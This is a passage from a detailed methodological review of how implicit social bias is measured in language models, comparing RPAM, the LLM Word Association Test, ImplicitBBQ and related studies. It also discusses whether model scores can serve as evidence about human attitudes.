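P is also easier to interpret than d, because d can be the same whether the groups' values of P are .49 and .51 or .2 and .8. Reporting P for each group alongside d would let readers see how large the difference is.

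### Two templates, two levels of accuracy

RPAM uses the template in step 1 for single words and another for longer phrases: `This sentence and this word are associated: "This is [TARGET]" and "`. With either template, all ten classic tests on the smallest GPT-2 come out in the same direction as in people. The templates' results differ much more when the task is to match human ratings of ordinary words. The table gives rank correlations for GPT-2 and two newer open models from Mistral, the second of which was trained further to follow instructions.

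| Model | Word similarity, short template | Word similarity, long template | Pleasantness, short template | Pleasantness, long template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | .57 | .74 | .67 | .72 |
| Mistral-7B | .65 | .77 | .70 | .73 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .78 | .67 | .71 | .56 |

(The .79 and .85 above are for the same GPT-2 scores on pleasantness, with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.)

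The best earlier result for word similarity in GPT-2 on this list was .66, from *VAST*. RPAM is either clearly better or clearly worse than the older method, depending on the template. Hodel and colleagues write that the short template is better for single words, but their figures support this only for Mistral-7B-Instruct. With GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, the long template did better on single words too, so a template that works well on one model may not work well on another.

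Both templates gave the expected sign on all ten classic tests, so counting expected signs can't separate the template that agrees well with human judgements from the one that agrees only moderately here.

The perfect result on GPT-2 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt was tuned on that model. Hodel and colleagues took a published prompt for finding antonyms, changed "antonyms" to "associated", and tested variations of it on GPT-2. They judged each variation by its agreement with human ratings of word similarity and pleasantness, and by the effect sizes on the ten tests. They then validated the finished method with the same three kinds of data. The Mistral models are a fairer test because nobody tuned the templates on them, and all ten effects had the expected sign there too.

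The comparison with earlier work also depends on which earlier result is used. For pleasantness, Hodel and colleagues compare RPAM's .79 and .85 with the .76 from *VAST* for the repaired top layer of GPT-2, but the repaired layer 8 reached .87. RPAM's main advantage over *VAST* is convenience, since users don't have to choose a layer or delete a component.

### Does RPAM predict what a model writes?

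To find out, Hodel and colleagues gave each model a task it could do and compared the results with the same model's RPAM scores. The first row of the table gives rank correlations. The other two rows give F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which guessing would score about .5 and a perfect match would score 1.

| Model and task | Agreement with RPAM | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct rates 398 words for pleasantness | .73 | .89 |
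| Mistral-7B labels 804 phrases from film reviews as positive or negative | .74 | .93 |
| A larger GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews, labels 856 phrases | .92 | .92 |

These links are much stronger than earlier studies of text models had led people to expect. But as the right-hand column shows, college students' ratings from 1986 are a better predictor of Mistral-7B-Instruct's word ratings than RPAM scores are.

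More importantly, none of the three tasks involves a social group. The disappointing results that motivated RPAM were about social bias, and a method that predicts whether a model will call "sunrise" pleasant may not predict whom the model will recommend for a job. Testing this would require computing RPAM scores for names from two groups in many models and checking whether the models with larger gaps between the groups' scores also treat applicants with those names more unequally.

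RPAM also needs the next-word scores, which the developers of some models, including GPT-4, don't release. For those models, researchers have only the written answers.

### The LLM Word Association Test

GPT-4 seemed almost free of bias on the standard tests of 2023. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such tests were too easy to recognise and adapted the IAT into a sorting task for chat models.

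The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, half from one category and half from another, such as seven about weddings and seven about offices. It also gives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and tells the model to write one of them after each word. The score is

bias = (Julia's wedding words / all of Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all of Ben's words) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1. If Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The reverse gives −1, and an even mixture gives 0.

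In one of the published examples, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy", giving seven to each. Five of the subjects assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of those assigned to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = .43. On a list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, GPT-4 put "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one, for a score of 1.

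The formula divides by the number of words each name receives, which can produce odd scores when a model gives one name far more words than the other. The worked example from Bai and colleagues instead divides by the length of each word list. In it, Julia gets 3 of the 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of the 7 office words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = .29. Julia has four words in total and Ben has ten, so the formula as printed gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = .35. The gap can be much wider. If a model writes "Julia" after a single wedding word and "Ben" after the other 13 words, dividing by each name's total gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = .54, which looks like a substantial stereotype, while dividing by list length gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = .14. The two methods agree only if each name gets half the words or the score is zero, so a study needs to state which one it used.

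The full experiment covered eight models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and four open models based on Llama) and 21 stereotypes. Nine of the stereotypes were about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that included age and body weight. Each model sorted words for every stereotype 50 times with each of four versions of the prompt, for a total of 33,600 prompts.

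Bai and colleagues report stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), contains the detailed tables, whose captions give the number as 15 to 17, depending on the version of the prompt. The average score across all models and stereotypes was between .24 and .31. Larger models tended to score higher. On the first version of the prompt, GPT-4 averaged .39 and the smallest Llama chat model averaged .03.

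A chat model can score 1 even when its association is weak, because it has to choose one word each time. Suppose that after every pleasant word a model gives "white" a probability of 55% and "black" 45%, and the reverse after every unpleasant word. If it always writes the more probable word, it scores 1. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, it scores .10 on average. Each choice also becomes part of the text that the model reads before making the next one. After "marvelous – white, superb – white", the model may be continuing a pattern, so a list of 16 words is closer to one observation than to 16.

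### Association scores, vectors and decisions

Bai and colleagues compared the sorting test with the older method by also calculating WEAT scores from vectors, using the prompts as templates. The two kinds of score correlated at .36 across individual prompts and at .72 after averaging over the prompts for each stereotype. Because GPT-4's own vectors aren't public, the researchers used vectors from two separate OpenAI embedding models, so some of the disagreement could reflect differences between the systems. When they used an open Llama 3 model for both measurements, the scores again agreed on average but not prompt by prompt, and the agreement was better in the middle layers.

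They then tested whether associations predict decisions. In a typical prompt, the model writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across all models and topics, about 65% of the choices in the main run went against the disadvantaged group, compared with the 50% an unbiased model would average.

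GPT-4's association scores predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If decisions were evenly split at a score of 0, about 73% would be discriminatory at a score of 1. The association scores also predicted decisions better than the scores from vectors did.

A serious weakness of that result is that GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. Bai and colleagues did this to pair each set of associations with a decision, as a psychologist would compare two answers from the same person. But a model that has just written "wedding – Julia" has those words in its context when it assigns the workshops. It may be staying consistent with its previous answer, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence of how a model decides when it hasn't sorted any words first. One way to check would be to paste in a sorted list from a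 different run and see whether the decision follows it.

The separate runs of the two tests avoid this problem, and in those runs the link disappears. Bai and colleagues report the average association and decision scores for each of the 21 stereotypes in the main run, and the correlation between the two sets of averages is about −.1. Words for skin tone had the strongest association (.78) but led to nearly even decisions (54% against the disadvantaged group). Asian names had no association with unpleasant words (−.03), but 78% of the decisions went against the Asian names.

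This doesn't prove that the associations have no influence. For names, the sorting test uses pleasant and unpleasant words while the decision is about high-status and low-status jobs, so the two tests measure different stereotypes. Refusals also changed which models contributed to each average. Still, a company that used the sorting scores to decide where to look for discrimination would have started with skin tone and overlooked names. Bai and colleagues recommend the test only as a first indicator of a problem, and even for that use, a low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate.

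The form of the decision also matters. GPT-4 was much less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. When a model divides two subjects between a man and a woman, it must give each person a different one, so a slight preference is enough to decide who gets which.

### How wording changes the scores

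Bai and colleagues worded the same instruction three ways, telling the model to "pick", "assign" or "choose" a name for each word. In a fourth version, they replaced the attribute words with synonyms that GPT-4 suggested. The table gives average scores across the eight models.

| Test | "Pick" | "Assign" | "Choose" | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white"; pleasantness | .71 | .82 | .81 | .70 |
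| African American and White names; pleasantness | −.03 | −.11 | −.01 | −.01 |
| Men and women; career and family | .36 | .44 | .54 | .14 |
| Men and women; science and humanities | .30 | .41 | .44 | .26 |
| Young and old; pleasantness | .42 | .59 | .56 | .36 |

The larger effects keep the same direction, unlike those that reversed in CLIP and GPT-2, but their sizes vary. The average career score was 50% higher with "choose" than with "pick", and some individual models changed more. The largest Llama model scored .04 with "pick", .38 with "assign" and .65 with "choose", so an experimenter could have found no career stereotype or a strong one, depending on the verb. The drop with synonyms is harder to interpret, because a synonym can be a poorer example of its category than the original word.

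One GPT-4 result looks like a technical fault. With the first instruction, the model scored exactly −1 for Arab and Muslim names in all 50 runs, which would mean a perfect preference for those names. With the other two instructions, it scored .21 and .12. The −1 could also occur if the scoring program failed to recognise any of the names in the answers, because both fractions in the formula would then count as zero. That seems more likely than a complete reversal caused by changing "assign" to "pick".

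#### Naming a group or implying it

The first two rows of the table differ most. Models that read "black" and "white" scored between .70 and .82, while models that read names typical of each group scored about zero. But the two tests also used different attribute words, and some of the names were poor signals of race. "Johnson", which stood for African Americans, is also common among White Americans. The difference in scores therefore doesn't establish that naming a group brings out the bias.

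The words "black" and "white" are also ambiguous. The prompt doesn't mention people, and English speakers describe moods, humour and days as black without thinking of race. A model that writes "tragic – black" may be following that usage. Running the test with "Black people" and "White people", and again with two colours that don't name a race, would help separate the meanings.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite using a different kind of test. It asked 11 models questions about two people, such as which of them has trouble remembering things, without giving enough information to answer. Some versions stated the group ("an old man") and others only implied it ("Person A has wrinkles"). In open-weight models, bias was more than six times higher when the group was only implied. For example, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when a person was described as Muslim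 or named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the person was described as praying five times a day.

The difference in format probably explains the disagreement. In *ImplicitBBQ*, a model can answer "unknown", and explicitly mentioning religion or age seems to prompt it to do so. The sorting task has no such option, so naming the group can't make the model more cautious and instead gives it the clearest cue for sorting the words.

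Vedula and colleagues also checked their cues more carefully than most. They started with 140 phrases and asked 110 people which group each phrase suggested. Only 60 produced enough agreement to use. No cue for race passed, so the test leaves race out. The strongest bias they found was about caste, which the sorting test of 2025 did not cover.

#### Language and the order of the options

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to attach "transgender" or "cisgender" to positive and negative words in eight categories. Cisgender describes people whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at their birth. In both languages, most models put "transgender" after the negative words more often, most consistently for appearance, risk and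 truthfulness. When asked directly whether it was appropriate to attribute negative characteristics to transgender people, every model said no.

The results agree in two languages, so they are less likely to depend on a quirk of English phrasing. The meaning of the association is still unclear, because the list for risk includes "suicide", "assault", "harassment" and "self-harm", which sympathetic writers often use to describe harm that transgender people suffer. That explanation is much less plausible for the appearance words, such as "ugliness" and "repulsive".

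In a second experiment, the same models chose which of two patients should get a medical appointment first. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections and mental health care, while most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. A negative association with transgender people therefore didn't always lead to lower priority. The choices seem to reflect assumptions about which patients belong in which clinic. Giving both patients symptoms of equal urgency made the preferences smaller but didn't remove them.

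Hirsch and colleagues presented every pair of patients twice, with the order reversed, and Bai and colleagues shuffled the names and words in each prompt. When measuring word similarity, RPAM similarly runs each pair of words in both orders and averages the results. These precautions stop a preference for the first option from favouring one group, but they can also hide that preference. A model that always picked the first patient would choose transgender patients half the time and appear fair. Publishing the results separately for each order would reveal the preference and allow comparison with the order effect that Greenwald and colleagues found in people.

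#### Refusals

A model can also decline to sort the words. Bai and colleagues report refusal rates of 20% in the decision test and 0% in the association test. Their earlier tables conflict with the 0%, because some cells are blank where, they explain, the model refused to give any response. For the smallest Llama chat model, 6 of the 21 associations are blank in the main run, including guilt, weapons, Islam and disability.

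Averages over the remaining answers can mislead. The average for decisions about Black and White children covers only four of the eight models, because the other four have blank cells. If the most cautious models refuse and the rest answer, the average describes only the less cautious ones. And if a model refuses only the prompts on which it would have been most biased, its score improves even if its associations haven't changed.

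### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the sorting test with and without this reasoning. They kept 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study and tested each one 50 times per condition.

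| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | .41 | .13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .59 | .18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .52 | .49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .46 |

Reasoning cut the score by about two thirds in the first two rows and made no significant difference in the others. The Claude result is the most convincing, since the researchers used one model and switched its reasoning on or off. The OpenAI comparison used two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step, which may not have the same effect.

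The result also depended on the topic. Across all the models, the largest reductions were for associations between race and guilt and between gender and careers, both widely recognised stereotypes. The results for skin tone and body weight hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have ordinary meanings unrelated to people. A model that reasons about the prompt may therefore not detect a bias to correct.

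A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. It used words that people and models rate as neutral but that tend to appear near unpleasant words, such as "cause" ("cause damage"), or near pleasant ones, such as "restore" ("restore peace"). Models without reasoning followed these patterns more often than chance when matching the words with unpleasant and pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce the effect. Reasoning therefore seems to let some models detect and avoid social stereotypes without weakening learned word associations in general.

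Apsel and Jones point out that the lower scores could mean less bias or better performance on this particular test. Results from other tasks give some reason for caution. In *ImplicitBBQ*, step-by-step reasoning didn't come close to removing the extra bias for implied groups. Showing the models a few worked examples cut that bias by 79%, but bias about caste was still four times as high as in any other category. In the appointment experiment, requiring an explanation made several models' choices more even for gynaecology and prostate care. It made little difference for HIV tests, and for mental health care it increased the preference for transgender patients. Some models justified this preference by saying that transgender people often face additional stress.

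### Is a visible sorting task "implicit"?

People who take the IAT can usually tell what it measures, but the result is hard to control because it depends on differences of a fraction of a second in their response times. In the LLM Word Association Test, the model reads the names and words and is scored on its written answer. The test therefore works like a questionnaire that asks a person to write "Julia" or "Ben" beside each word.

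Bai and colleagues reply that "implicit" describes the indirect method of measurement, not the state of the model, and they warn against comparing the scores with human ones. Their terminology became more careful between the preprint, which calls the measure "LLM Implicit Bias", and the journal article, which calls it the LLM Word Association Test.

The word-sorting test did find something that direct questions had missed, but it doesn't show why the model sorts the words as it does. There is no correct way to assign "wedding" and "office" to Julia and Ben, so a model that must choose has little to go on apart from the stereotype. A person who rejected the stereotype might sort the words the same way, assuming that was what the puzzle asked for. Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model that scores zero, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes at all. Adding "either"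 as a third option would help to distinguish a model that can recognise the stereotype from one that applies it even when it doesn't have to.

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) came closer to the human procedure by using a task with correct answers. The model sees one word, such as "salary", and two combined categories. In the easy block, these are "male or career" and "female or family". In the hard block, they are "male or family" and "female or career". "Salary" belongs with career in both blocks, so a model that follows the rule always gets it right. The score is the difference in accuracy between the blocks, which is above zero if a stereotype interferes with following the rule.

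They also counted refusals separately from mistakes. Suppose a model answers all 80 words correctly in the easy block, but in the hard block it refuses 8 and gets the other 72 right. Counting refusals as errors would create an apparent interference effect of 10 percentage points, even though the model never confused the categories. In this experiment the models gave a valid answer more than 98% of the time, so refusals had little effect on the results.

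Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate in the hard block of the career test (95% interval 2.6 to 17.3), or about seven words in 80. Its effect on the science and arts test was 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.7 points on the career test, and GPT-5 showed no clear effect on either test. These effects are far smaller than the scores near 1 that some models get when they sort words without a correct answer, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

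Cohen and Kincaid suggest that the models may differ because they were trained differently. Reasoning may also explain the difference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 does so only if the user turns the feature on, and the experiment used the default settings. The experiment also did not vary the wording of the prompt, and it showed each model each word only once per block. Running Claude Sonnet 4 again with reasoning on, and with several versions of the instructions, would show whether the seven extra mistakes come from the model or from its setup.

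## Using model scores as evidence about human attitudes

Social scientists who run association tests on models often want to learn about people. They can't interview the public of 1850, but they can train a model on its books. To get from the model's score to a statement about people's attitudes, they have to assume four things:

1. People's attitudes affect the text they write and the pictures they publish.
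2. A model trained on a sample of this material learns the resulting associations.
3. The test recovers those associations from the model.
4. The score represents a particular population, such as American adults.

### What can go wrong at each step

Text reflects many things besides attitudes. Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues found in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* that GloVe places "business" closer to "family" than to "career". They suggest that the common phrase "family business" is the cause. The phrase expresses no opinion about men or women, but it could affect the test result because "business" is one of the test's career words.

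People also write very different amounts. Suppose that 10 people in a town of 100 link some group strongly with unpleasantness (.8 on an invented scale) and write 90% of the town's text. The other 90 have a weak link (.1) and write the rest. The average association is .17 per person but .73 when weighted by how much each person writes, and a model trained on the text would learn something close to .73. For GPT-2, Reddit users also affected the balance by choosing which pages went into the training text.

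Developers then filter the text they collect. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, cite evidence that automatic quality filters reject text in non-standard varieties of a language more often than standard text. A model may therefore learn about the people who speak those varieties mainly from what others write about them. Rare words cause a related problem, as with the African American names that GloVe placed near neither pleasant nor unpleasant words.

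Many models also get later training, in which people rate their answers and developers try to reduce known biases. A low score from such a model could mean that the public has little bias or that the later training hid the bias the model had learned. Anyone studying the public should use the version from before this training, if the developer has released it. Some newer training text also comes from other AI models, which makes scores harder to interpret as evidence about people.

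The test can fail even if the model has learned the association. For example, changing the prompt reversed CLIP's result on race, so a researcher could have drawn opposite conclusions about people from the same model.

Finally, a model's score is evidence about human attitudes only if it can be tied to a particular population. The web pages used to train GloVe come from writers in many countries, and nobody chose those writers to represent Americans or any other group.

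A good match between text and attitudes doesn't show which influenced the other, since people also pick up associations from what they read and hear. Porshnev and colleagues trained small models on different collections of British English and compared them with people's response times. On average, 200 million words of television subtitles gave a better match than 2 billion words of web pages. The people who write and speak on television are a small part of the population, so the subtitles may predict viewers' associations because viewers hear so much television language. The direction of influence would matter to a historian who treats a decade's books as the opinions of everyone at the time, though not to someone who only wants a prediction.

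### The case for using models

Using model scores has large practical advantages. *ML-EAT* lists studies that used word vectors to look for bias in 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, travel writing, fifty years of song lyrics, legal opinions and intensive care notes. Another study it lists covered 24 languages. Collecting equivalent data from people would be very expensive or, for the older material, impossible. Testing a published model costs almost nothing, so a psychologist can try hundreds of topics before deciding which to study with participants.

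There is also evidence that model scores predict people's average scores on IATs. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used results from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take these tests. They had about 200,000 responses to 95 tests, each measuring how positively people respond to one thing compared with another, such as dogs and cats, astrology and science, or gay and straight people. They averaged the responses to each test, which gave them 95 human scores to predict.

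They made the predictions from word2vec vectors trained on news articles, using two main methods. One was WEAT with its original pleasant and unpleasant words. The other, the Valence Estimation Model, works in three steps:

1. Take 13,915 ordinary words that people have rated for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 9.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector.
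3. Use the regression to estimate ratings for the two things in an IAT, such as "dogs" and "cats", and subtract one from the other.

The table gives the share of the variation in the 95 human scores that each predictor explains (R²).

| Predictor | Share explained |
|---|---|
| WEAT with the original words | .13 |
| WEAT with all the rated words, split into positive and negative | .20 |
| Valence Estimation Model | .26 |
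| People's own stated preferences | .24 |
| Stated preferences and the Valence Estimation Model together | .41 |

A share of .26 corresponds to a correlation of .51, which is respectable for a method that uses no IAT results. The vectors also add information that people's stated preferences lack. The model predicted people's explicit attitudes less well than their IAT scores, and of 11 self-report measures, it did best on participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes (.13). This suggests that text is a better guide to cultural associations than to personal opinions.

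The result doesn't support using the standard WEAT effect size to measure how biased people are. Bhatia and Walasek used the raw gap, without dividing by the standard deviation, because that division made scores hard to compare between tests.

Accuracy also depended on the type of test. The Valence Estimation Model explained .55 of the variation for IATs that used words but only .12 for those that used pictures. For the picture tests, Bhatia and Walasek had to look up a phrase such as "old people", and the model wrongly predicted that people would prefer old people to young people and Pepsi to Coke. The second error probably occurred because "coke" can also mean a drug or a fuel. When participants supplied better words for the pictures, the share explained across all the tests rose from .26 to .32, though the researchers tried this only after seeing the first results.

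The study shows that vectors can help predict which topics produce larger biases, but not which populations have them. Bhatia and Walasek split the participants at the median on ten demographic variables, and the predictions worked for both halves each time. But one set of vectors makes only one prediction per topic, so it would predict the same attitude for both halves even if their attitudes differed greatly.

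### A bias that seemed to return in the 1990s

Comparing populations over time requires a separate model for each period. *ML-EAT* used HistWords, a collection of word vectors trained separately on each decade of Google Books. For every decade from the 1810s to the 1990s, the researchers tested whether mathematics words were closer to male terms than arts words were. They replaced three of the original words, including "symphony", which became "music", because some decades had no usable vectors for them.

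The usual effect size (Level 1) fell to .07 around 1960 and then rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, a level not seen since the 1920s. Someone with only these numbers might start looking for the cause of a revival in gender stereotypes. The separate results for each subject (Level 2) make that much less convincing:

| Decades | Mathematics significantly tied to | Arts significantly tied to |
|---|---|---|
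| 1810s–1890s | Neither | Female terms |
| 1900s | Male terms | Female terms |
| 1910s–1930s | Neither | Female terms |
| 1940s–1990s | Neither | Neither |

In the books of the 1990s, mathematics leaned slightly towards male terms (0.38) and the arts slightly towards female terms (−0.18), but neither effect was significant. The books of the 1920s did have a clear link between the arts and women, although the two decades had similar Level 1 scores.

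*ML-EAT* concludes that the underlying pattern had not changed by the 1990s, which goes too far in the other direction. With eight words in each attribute list, an effect for one group has to reach roughly 0.8 to be significant. In the GloVe tests with lists of this length, 0.83 was significant and 0.63 wasn't. An effect of 0.38 could therefore be real without being significant. The safest conclusion is that the gap between the two subjects widened relative to the spread of the scores, and that the lists are too short to show whether either subject was tied to a gender.

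The widening could also have causes other than attitudes. A change in the mix of books, such as a larger share of textbooks, would change the vectors even if no author's views had changed, and training involves some randomness. Researchers could test for both by splitting each decade's books into random halves, training a new model on each half, and repeating this with the mix of genres held constant. If the score for the 1990s varied between .3 and 1.5 across these models, it would not be evidence of a revival.

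Even a stable score for a past decade would be hard to validate. Psychologists introduced the IAT in 1998, so there are no human results from 1850 or 1920 to compare it with. Historians can use other records, such as the number of women who studied mathematics, but these describe what people did and were allowed to do, which may differ from what they thought.

### People and models on the same material

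Present-day comparisons can use the same words with both people and models. Oldenhof and colleagues did this for Straattaal, which developed among young people in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic or Berber. "Doekoe", for example, means money. They wanted to know how strongly people and models associate Straattaal words with people from a migration background.

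In an ordinary IAT, 83 Dutch speakers sorted six Straattaal words, their standard Dutch equivalents, and names such as Samira and Thomas. The average score was .99 on a scale from −2 to 2, a strong association between Straattaal and the migrant names. On a Dutch version of the LLM Word Association Test, which runs from −1 to 1, all seven models tested had a significant association in the same direction, but their scores ranged from .05 for Qwen3-30B to .87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

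A researcher who used Qwen would have concluded that the Dutch public barely makes this association, while one who used Claude would have concluded that the association is very strong. Because the two tests use different scales, nobody can tell which model is closest to the human result of .99.

Oldenhof and colleagues therefore gave the models' sorting task to 40 more people. They scored .84 on average, and in 100 of 160 attempts they assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. They had apparently recognised the two categories and sorted by rule, which supports the earlier suspicion that the task is a kind of questionnaire. Claude and the human participants had similar scores, but this doesn't show that they reached those scores in the same way.

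Other results point to differences between models and people. Naming the language varieties and social groups in the instructions raised the models' scores by .36 on average but had no effect on people's. The models' sorting scores also correlated more strongly with their answers to direct questions about migration background (.58) than people's IAT scores did with theirs (.19). The IAT may measure something in people that their direct answers don't, whereas a model's two scores may both measure the same association.

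The methods used with people and models were most alike in the direct ratings, where both rated each variety on six scales, including age, social class and how positive it seemed. GPT-5.1's ratings correlated at .94 with people's. But for the differences between Straattaal and standard Dutch, which a study of attitudes would report, the models' correlations with people ranged from −.54 to .71. These figures are rough because there were only six scales, but they show that a model can match people's ratings overall and still get the difference between varieties wrong.

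#### Gender and careers

Porshnev and colleagues tested far more models on a single topic. They took response times from 802,070 people in Britain and the United States who did the gender and career IAT between 2005 and 2021. They then checked whether the distances between words in 675 variants of 25 language models predicted how quickly people responded to the same word pairs. The models ranged from simple counts of neighbouring words to versions of Llama and Mistral with up to 70 billion parameters.

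Distances between words in Llama 2 7B had the strongest correlation with people's response times, at .66, compared with .60 for the best word2vec variant and .49 for the best model based on simple word counts. These are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the correlation. People responded more slowly to words that were further apart in most models, as expected, but faster to words that were further apart in GloVe and the large language models. Llama's correlation of .66 is therefore in the wrong direction. It shows that Llama's distances contain information about response times, but it isn't evidence that Llama has learned the human association.

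Porshnev and colleagues point out that training to reduce bias can't be the main explanation for the reversed correlation, because GloVe never had such training. They also found that people respond faster to names than to ordinary nouns, and that names have shorter distances in large language models. Together, these two findings should produce a correlation in the expected direction, so the reversal is still unexplained.

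The study's robustness check was also less demanding than it looks. The researchers split the participants into two random halves, and the results for the halves correlated at more than .99. With about 400,000 people in each half, the average response times were bound to be nearly identical. Both halves also saw the same words, so the check can't show whether the best of 675 variants would do well with new words.

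#### Faces

CLIP's outputs can be compared with patterns of human categorisation. *ML-EAT* cites evidence in CLIP of hypodescent, the historical practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. Wolfe and Caliskan compared the portraits CLIP chose for each American state with the implicit bias of White residents, but the comparison was indirect because those residents hadn't judged the portraits.

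A more direct approach is to have people and CLIP judge how friendly the same faces look. But a high correlation between their judgements could mislead. Hausladen and colleagues found that a smile affects CLIP's judgements more than age does. If people also respond strongly to smiles, their judgements will correlate with CLIP's even if CLIP rates one racial group lower and people don't. Such a study should therefore report the gap between racial groups for people and for CLIP, as well as the correlation.

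### What the human test measures

Researchers often treat agreement between a model's scores and IAT results as a sign that their method works. This is a weaker check than it would be if psychologists agreed on what the IAT measures.

Defenders of the Implicit Association Test now make a fairly modest claim. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend using "implicit" to mean only that the test measures attitudes indirectly, because participants sort words and never report an attitude. This definition doesn't require the attitude to be unconscious, and *Pressured to be proud?* quotes the psychologists Gawronski and Corneille, who say there is no empirical evidence that such tests capture attitudes people are unaware of.

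Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, doubts that the IAT measures a separate kind of attitude. In one large dataset on race, IAT scores correlated at .31 with people's own ratings but only .24 with evaluative priming, another indirect test. If both indirect tests measured a hidden attitude that self-reports miss, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-reports. Schimmack also estimates that even a perfectly reliable IAT would let researchers explain only about 2% more of the variation in behaviour. Other psychologists analysed the same data with a different statistical model and found that the IAT did help predict some outcomes.

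The choice of human test can also change the conclusion. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* covered 250 outcomes and found that no two of the four tests led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of analyses. A model's scores might therefore match human implicit bias as measured by one test but not by another.

Researchers also disagree about the IAT's zero point. Some critics argue that a person with no racial preference would score about half a standard deviation above zero, so the IAT overstates the proportion of people who prefer White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues defend the usual zero point with an analysis of 36 studies. The zero point of WEAT is also ambiguous.

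Agreement between the two kinds of test is also weak evidence if both have the same flaw. The 2021 guidelines warn that a category with unfamiliar examples will wrongly appear to be disliked, because people sort unfamiliar words slowly. In GloVe, rare names end up far from pleasant words. If African American names are both unfamiliar to many participants and rare in web text, the IAT and WEAT could both show a preference for European American names without measuring dislike. To rule this out, a study would need names from both groups that are equally familiar to the participants and equally common in the text.

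Agreement in direction is particularly easy to achieve on the ten classic tests, and RPAM achieved it with both its weaker and its better template. Agreement on the size of a bias, or on topics where people's responses are surprising, would be a harder test.

### An average, one person's attitude and a simulated answer

A score from a model trained on many people's text is at best an average, and averages can be more stable than individual scores. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, describe data from 18 college campuses where students took an IAT twice. Scores from the two occasions correlated at .25 for individual students but .72 for campus averages. Payne and colleagues think the averages measure the social environment, while their critics think they summarize individual attitudes that the IAT measures poorly. Both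 sides agree that averaging removes much of the random error.

The size of that error follows from the test's reliability, r, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, give the standard formula:

standard error of one person's score = SD × √(1 − r)

Across studies of the IAT, r averages about .50. In the Straattaal experiment, the standard deviation was .34, so the standard error would be .34 × √.50, or about .24. The 95% interval for someone who scored .99 would then run from about .52 to 1.46. The interval for the average of all 83 people is much narrower, from about .92 to 1.06. Cummins and Hussey instead estimated the error for individuals by resampling each person's responses, and found that a race score of .35, which Project Implicit used to call a "moderate" bias,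 has an interval from .02 to .68.

Even if a model's score matches the average human attitude perfectly, it can't show what any one person thinks or how common an attitude is. The same average could come from a mild association that everyone shares or a strong one held by a minority.

Averaging also does not remove errors that affect everyone in the same way. Payne and colleagues make this point about the IAT, and it applies equally to text. Training on ten times as many web pages would make an association more precise, but if the pages come from the same unrepresentative writers, the model will learn the same wrong average.

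Researchers sometimes ask a chat model to answer as if it belonged to a particular group. This produces a simulated survey answer, which differs from both a corpus average and a real person's attitude. Oldenhof and colleagues told models to respond as someone who did or didn't use Straattaal, then compared the models' answers with those of actual users and non-users.

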